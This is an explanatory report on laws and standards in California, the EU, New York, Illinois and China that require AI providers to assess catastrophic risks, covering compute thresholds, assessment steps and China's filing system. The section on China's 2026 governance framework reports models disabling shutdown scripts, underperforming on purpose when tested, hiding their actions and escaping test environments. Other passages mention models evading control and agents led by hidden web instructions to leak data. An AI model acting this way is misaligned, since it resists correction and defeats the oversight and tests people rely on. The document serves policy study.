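# Regulatory duties on generative AI providers to assess long-term and catastrophic risks

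## What are the duties to assess catastrophic and long-term AI risks, and how did they arise?

California law requires the largest AI companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of the catastrophic risks of using their own most advanced models in-house, such as a model evading the systems that oversee it. They must do so every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The duty comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. SB 53 is one of a group of rules, most of them made since 2024, requiring companies that build or offer generative AI to examine whether their systems could cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone write malware or make a biological weapon, or by escaping human control.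 China, the European Union and three US states have such rules, which differ considerably in how much work they require and in the consequences for companies that skip it.

Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that is trained on large amounts of data and produces text, images, audio or video on request. The model is the trained core of such a product, and the service is the product the public uses. A provider, called a "developer" in US laws, is a company that develops a model or offers one to the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Because capability is hard to check from outside, the US state laws instead use the amount of computation used in training (more than 10^26 arithmetic operations).

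### Three legal names for severe risk

China uses the term "long-term risk" in a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). The document defines six other terms but not this one. It only gives examples of AI that calls for caution, such as a model able to copy itself, and does not specify a time span.

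The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and the examples in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, range from chemical weapons to disinformation. A model could therefore pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone, for example by flooding an election campaign with convincing falsehoods.

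"Catastrophic risk", the American term, is much narrower. SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
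- it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A clear example of a catastrophic risk is a model that gives an attacker step-by-step help releasing a nerve agent. The risk does not count if the same information is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

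The difference matters for a model that tends to copy itself to outside servers. China's document and the EU recital both explicitly mention self-replication. In California, the tendency is a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably contribute to harm above those thresholds.

### The steps of an assessment

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so assessing a risk means judging both. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written for the EU, gives the most detailed official account of how to do this. Its account can be read as seven steps, which can be illustrated with the danger that a model helps an amateur make a pathogen.

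The provider first *identifies* the danger and writes scenarios that describe who the user is, what they lack and where the model would supply it. It then *measures* what the model can do, using methods such as sets of test questions, red-teaming (testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour) and uplift studies, which compare how much people achieve with the model and with other tools. Test scores alone do not establish the risk, because a model may answer virology questions very well while few of its users have both a laboratory and the wish to do harm. The provider therefore also *estimates* how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Under the code, the provider may express this estimate in numbers, such as a percentage range and a sum in euros, or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high".

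Next the provider *decides* whether the risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers defined mainly by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities and users can defeat safeguards. If the risk is too high, the provider must *reduce* it, for example by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or admitting only vetted users. It must then assess the model again from the beginning, and it may not proceed until the risk is acceptable. It *documents* its method for all its models in a safety framework and the results for each model in a model report, which includes the reasons for going ahead and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Finally, the code requires it to *report* by giving both documents to the AI Office, the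 European Commission's supervisor for such models.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is a weak point in the process, because the provider itself sets the acceptable level. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that almost no companies had defined theirs. It argued that tiers fixed in advance would stop companies from adjusting their tolerance when a release was near. The tiers only partly prevent this, because the code also lets a provider change the level by updating its framework. But the provider must record how and why it made the change, and the AI Office receives the new version within five business days.

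Few rules require the whole sequence. The US government's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) called for test results and a description of safeguards, but its reporting section did not require companies to estimate a likelihood or hold a model back. SB 53 requires large providers to describe how they set thresholds, reduce risks and review both before release, and then to do as they described. It does not require a separate estimate of probability, and the state sets no acceptable level of risk. China's 2024 document contains even less on this point. It tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, but that sentence is in chapter 4, and the assessment it prescribes covers only chapters 5 to 8.

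### What a breach costs

The wording of a duty says little about its force. That depends on the instrument, and there are four kinds.

The EU and California both back their duties with penalties. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion. According to the European Commission, those duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and fines since 2 August 2026. In California, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

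China's technical document is a recommended standard, so it has no penalties of its own and its effect depends on the officials who use it. Regulators may use it to judge how safe a service is. A provider going through the filing procedure submits a safety assessment to the authorities and is expected to follow the document's method. A provider that ignores the document therefore submits an assessment that falls short of the standard regulators may apply.

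The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that declines to sign, or signs and then departs from the code, does not break the Act by that alone, but it loses this easier route and must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance under Article 55. CSET overstates the benefit of signing when it calls it a "presumption of conformity". Article 55 grants that presumption to providers that follow a harmonised European standard, which is a more formal kind of document, and under the code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

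A developer that breaks a voluntary public commitment risks, at most, damage to its reputation. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

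Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework, much as it would under a voluntary commitment, but once it has published the framework, the state can fine it for not complying. A cautious provider might therefore promise less to reduce its risk of a fine.

### From executive order to statute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly the most powerful general models, which could serve dangerous ends as well as useful ones. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished models, how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming tests. Until a federal agency had written guidance on such tests, companies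 had to report the results of any they had already run on four subjects listed in the Federal Register text: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make this a quarterly report, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit models for review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

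The reporting duty has ended, but parts of it spread to other jurisdictions. The Chinese document of February 2024 includes biological weapons, malicious software and self-replication. The EU's recital covers the same risks and cites "international approaches" as the source for that part of its list. California adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The present laws also grew out of a set of company promises. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would state the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and what the company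 would do on reaching them. If no safeguard could bring the risk back under the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

California tried to go further that summer with Senate Bill 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required providers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that the bill would have required safety testing and audits. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many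 in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Goodwin attributes the veto to concern about innovation, which the veto message does express. But Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave more space to the objection that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He did not dispute the danger, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

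Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 followed, without the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* notes that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU's duties. New York and Illinois have their own laws.

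In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators explained why they would no longer rely on companies' promises. They wrote that the major companies had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

A counterargument is that early rules freeze immature methods. Newsom argued along these lines when he called AI a technology "still in its infancy", and the EU code acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The 2025 laws partly address this by letting providers choose their methods and requiring them to review those methods every year. They do much less to address Newsom's complaint about model size. SB 53 still selects models by the computation used to train them, though its findings state that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's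 Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the definition should change.

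## Which providers and models are covered?

In the EU, California, New York and Illinois, coverage depends mainly on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The three US states set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP and reserve the heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. China has no compute threshold, and coverage there depends on whether a service offered to the public could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

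### How to calculate training compute

A provider can estimate compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large language models of the "dense" type, in which every parameter helps to process every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

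Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The formula multiplies by 6 because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

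| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 100 trillion | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The middle row corresponds to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which the research group Epoch AI gives the same figure.

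Providers may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The guidelines put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would pass the EU threshold after about 23 days and the American one after nearly eight months.

The EU compute total includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the generation of private synthetic training data, even data the provider later discards. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a provider could report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was slightly over the threshold. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and other material modifications along with the original training run.

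### Exceptions to the EU threshold

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models well below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these smaller models have documentation and copyright duties but do not have to assess systemic risk.

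A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and can use test scores or forecasts to try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

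Safeguards do not count in this argument. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent stays in the class even if its provider has trained it to refuse, because the Commission treats this training as a way of managing the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

The standard of comparison changes as the technology advances. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If a new model used as much compute but performed no better, its provider would now have a good case for exemption.

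The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Recital 111 lists criteria such as the quality and size of the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there, but this is only one of several criteria. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

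### Revenue in the United States, public influence in China

SB 53, in the text published by AGORA, covers a company as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Only "large frontier developers" must write a safety framework and publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. These are covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

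A start-up with billions of dollars of investment but few customers could therefore train a frontier model without having to assess the model's catastrophic risks under SB 53. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but this company would be at the frontier despite its low revenue.

The second test in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally whether a model cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version uses California's compute and revenue tests. So does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

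*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California and New York place duties only on companies that develop models. A business that only builds a chatbot on another company's frontier model has no duties under these laws. The New York act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no such clause. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

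China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a safety assessment and a filing from providers whose public services have the capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise society. They set no minimum number of operations or users, so they can cover a chatbot that runs on a small model far below the Western thresholds. They do not cover a model, however capable, that its developer never offers to the public in China. User numbers matter more in the separate rules for human-like interaction services.

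### Modified and open-weight models, research and internal use

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself.

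Few modifications come near this limit. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could remove a model's safety training with that little compute and not become its provider under the one-third test. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because it calls the test only "indicative" and the underlying criterion is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

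SB 53 is less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. It counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later changes, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The more natural reading is that a company making small changes is not covered.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, the model's licence must allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute it, so a model licensed only for research does not qualify. SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it covers open-weight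 releases.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but California does not, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The difference probably has little practical effect for now, because a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $110 million. On the H100 figures above, it would take about 56 million chip-hours, at an assumed $2 each. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

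Internal use is a larger gap in the EU rules. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research and never intends to sell appears to fall outside the rules. In California, training the model is enough to bring the company under the law, and a large developer's safety framework must cover risks from internal use.

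### How many models exceed the thresholds?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Its list extends only to about mid-2025, so the present number is probably higher. Among the models with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

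Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is the best guide to how many models will be above the higher threshold in December 2026. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its central projection for the start of 2030 is more than 200. Mondaq's article on the Illinois law put the number in 2026 at only "a handful", which is closer to the conservative scenario. The number of companies with duties is smaller than the number of models because one company may have several.

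### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

One reason is that training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest.

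Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, can also keep a model under the threshold. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^24. Under the EU guidelines, the computation used to generate those answers counts towards the small model's total if the data are private, but the computation used to train the large model does not. The small model may therefore stay below 10^25 while acquiring much of the large one's ability. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final law does not. This gap matters most when someone other than the large model's developer does the distilling, because the developer already has duties for the large model.

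A model can also perform better when it uses more compute at run time, for instance by reasoning at length before answering or by producing many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime imposes a duty based on run-time compute. Such compute also complicates Epoch AI's count. The group often infers undisclosed training compute from test scores, but not for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their extra run-time compute distorts the comparison.

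Compute is useful as a first filter, mainly for practical reasons. A company can calculate it before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Dangerous abilities become apparent only when someone tests a model, so a law that covered only models known to be dangerous would require someone to test every model first. A compute threshold only has to select the companies that must do the testing. However, providers can establish the figure much more easily than anyone else can. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from models' test scores and checked the results against known values, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

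The threshold can also change. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, although the text as of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. In California, the Department of Technology's recommendations will become yearly, but they do not bind the legislature.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its aim, since it has to rise to follow the frontier but fall to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise the threshold or cope with a large number of models. *The Closing Window* argues that it must fall if companies can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute.

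SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". Updates of that kind would not bring a model trained with 10^25 operations under the law, even if such a model could help make a biological weapon in 2028. The EU's power of designation is only a partial remedy, because the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, which by then may be far ahead of it.

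## What does China require on long-term risks, malware and weapons?

In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, malware and weapons, but it set no test for compliance and left the instruction out of the national standard that followed. The subject now appears in guidance documents, a policy on AI agents and a draft compulsory standard. The binding part of the system is the filing procedure, in which officials test a chatbot before the public can use it. As far as outsiders can tell, they test mainly for political content.

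### The clause of February 2024

The instruction is in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The drafters included state institutes and several companies that would have to follow it, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI.

All of the requirements are in one sentence of chapter 4, "General Provisions". Providers "shall" pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and exercise caution toward AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. They must also focus on security risks such as the use of generative AI to write malware or to make biological or chemical weapons, though nuclear weapons are not listed.

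The document uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so the sentence is a requirement by the document's own terms. But it specifies no threshold, method, record or deadline, so neither a provider nor an official can prove whether the provider has been cautious.

The assessment leaves out chapter 4, so it does not fill the gap. The provider marks each provision on training data, the model's answers, the treatment of users and the tools for testing as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". It can therefore report that it fully meets the requirements without checking whether its model can write malware.

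### How a provider files a service

TC260 wrote the document to support the binding Interim Measures, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 of the measures requires the safety assessment and the filing but gives very little detail on how either works.

The fullest account of the practice comes from a pseudonymous analyst, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who read the official documents and interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points and described a procedure that kept changing, so details may well be different now. In outline, it worked like this:

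1. The provider enters its algorithm in an online registry that dates from 2022, when regulators created it for recommendation algorithms. This step is largely a formality.
2. If the service is open to the public, a second and much harder filing follows. Accounts differ on whether the company or the authorities start it.
3. The provider assesses its own service and submits the report, together with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
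4. It creates test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials, or agencies working for them, then try out the model before release.
5. If they are not satisfied, the provider adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
6. The authorities publish the successful filing. They appear to stay in contact with the provider after the launch.

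TC260-003 lets the provider run the assessment in step 3 itself or hire an outside agency. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites industry insiders who say almost no providers hire one. When a company does the work itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part must all sign the report.

By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing. The government publishes only the successes, so the number of unsuccessful attempts is unknown. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again. Some companies may keep trying for a long time.

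Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies now only register their assessments with local offices of the regulator. Matt Sheehan argues that officials in practice withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, because officials see the model before the public does and can keep it offline.

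### What the tests measure

The self-assessment is based on 31 risks listed in an appendix to TC260-003. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, the promotion of terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

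Malware, weapons, deception by the model and self-replication are not among the 31 risks. A provider could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or danger to other people's health, but does not have to.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks | 160 |
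| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks | 2% of the sample |
| Answers to general questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

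The provider checks the general answers by hand, with a list of keywords and with a classification model, which is software trained to sort text into categories. The last row of the table is meant to stop companies from making their models refuse everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

These pass rates work for harms that are individually small, such as an insult or a factual error, but they work poorly for weapons. Suppose a provider voluntarily includes 20 questions about dangerous pathogens in its bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. If the model answers all ten dangerously, its score falls by only one percentage point and it can still pass easily, even though a single complete answer might enable serious harm.

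Question-and-answer tests also reveal little about self-replication. To find out whether a model can copy itself to another server, a tester has to give it tools and a computer and watch what it does. The tests don't require red-teaming either. Bit Wise points out that a model could pass them and still give forbidden information to a user who claims to need it for academic research.

In practice, officials often ask for more than the written minimum. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. These targets make the test harder to pass, but it still covers the same 31 risks.

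### The national standard drops the clause

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft national standard based on TC260-003, came out on 17 May 2024, less than three months after TC260-003 itself. The draft omits TC260-003's sentence on long-term risks, malware and weapons.

The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), did not restore it. This standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. Neither its main text nor its two appendices mention malware, biological or chemical weapons, self-replication or AI that deceives people. The letter T in the number marks a recommended standard, so this document is not binding either. But according to its introduction, it supports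 the filing procedure, and a national standard ranks above a technical document. A provider that files a service today will probably follow it rather than TC260-003.

A few provisions are partly related to the removed clause. The model must refuse "obviously extreme" questions, a term the standard does not define. The provider must demonstrate that generative AI is safe to use in each field the service covers, which might matter for a product aimed at biologists. The provider must also check the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants to make a model misbehave. The old clause was about a different risk, that a model might help an attacker.

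The final standard keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass rate. It moves the size of the question banks and the refusal rates into an appendix of reference methods, and it extends the questions to every language and medium the service supports. It also includes, as one optional way to improve a model, the use of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", which is closer to red-teaming than anything in the 2024 document.

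The draft gives no reason for dropping the clause. One of several possible explanations is a change of scope. The draft's new overview is about the "key issues that generative AI services currently face", and names cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A model that copies itself was hardly a current issue for a chatbot company in the spring of 2024. A change of scope explains the removal of malware less well, because malware is a cybersecurity problem and chatbots could already write code.

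Another possible explanation is that the clause was untestable. The final standard gives each requirement an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for deciding whether the provider complies, and nobody can write these for "exercise caution". But the drafters did not replace the clause with a testable requirement, though they could have, for instance by adding questions about weapons to the list a model must refuse.

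The drafters may also have wanted to lighten the burden on companies, although removing the clause on long-term risks did little to achieve this because the clause required almost nothing of them. Alibaba had publicly asked for looser rules on training data in April 2024. The final standard also dropped two demanding provisions that had been in TC260-003: a check on the supply of chips and software, and a rule that anyone building on another company's model must use one that has been through the filing procedure.

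The most convincing explanation is that TC260 moved the subject to a different kind of document. Four months after the draft standard, the committee published a framework that covers weapons and loss of control at greater length than the clause did. That would leave the standard to deal with everyday problems with chatbots. A provider can therefore complete the standard's assessment without mentioning catastrophic risk.

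### The three governance frameworks

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and all three versions are guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a "toolbox" rather than hard law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, made the same point about the third in a television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen added that regulators can still judge a company against it.

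Version 1.0 (September 2024) addressed both parts of the old clause. TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It also recommended that developers keep sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

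Keeping dangerous material out of training data acts earlier than a refusal, and users cannot get a model to reveal what it never learned. It works less well for knowledge that also has peaceful uses, because a model that can help a chemistry student has necessarily learned some of the chemistry behind weapons.

TC260 addressed this difficulty in version 2.0 of its framework (September 2025). In a passage that China Daily quotes, the committee noted that broad training data may include basic knowledge about such weapons, and that some systems can also search outside sources. Terrorists could use the two together to design and make a weapon. The framework calls this danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The phrase refers to dangerous knowledge spreading beyond anyone's control,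 not to an AI system escaping.

Version 2.0 separately describes escape, in which an AI system's intelligence suddenly leaps and the system then acquires resources and seeks power. It also adds preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260's framework also called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. The 2026 version again lists these guidelines as something to study, so they were still missing a year later.

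That version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026. The committee prepared it under the CAC's guidance, according to the official news agency's notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface states that AI is beginning to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can predict and control.

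The main change is that TC260 now cites industry reports of these risks occurring. In these reports, some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are still valid.

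Version 3.0 also covers malware again, in a stronger form. It describes attackers who carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and who may build cyberweapons that operate and spread by themselves. It also covers agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps) that attack a computer system without any malicious instruction, because the attack helps them complete a legitimate task.

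The framework grades risks by the setting in which a system works, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. These criteria are broader than the training-compute thresholds of the EU and the US states. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports five risk levels. It also notes that the Chinese list places catastrophic risks alongside threats to ideological security and treats foreign export controls on chips as a safety risk.

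In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of a state research institute that helped to write the framework, described an assessment system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

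### Agents and the rules still in preparation

China has come closest to specific rules in its policy on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Reuters calls the document both "guidelines" and "rules" and mentions no penalties, so it is safer to treat it as official guidance than as binding law.

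The policy came after an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026 and several agencies published warnings about it. One danger was that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. In its newsletter AI Safety in China, the research group Concordia AI said it expected the episode to speed up standards already in preparation.

On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems. The statement created no duty, but it shows that the agency in charge of filing takes loss of control seriously and is concerned about the same kind of incident that TC260 described two weeks later.

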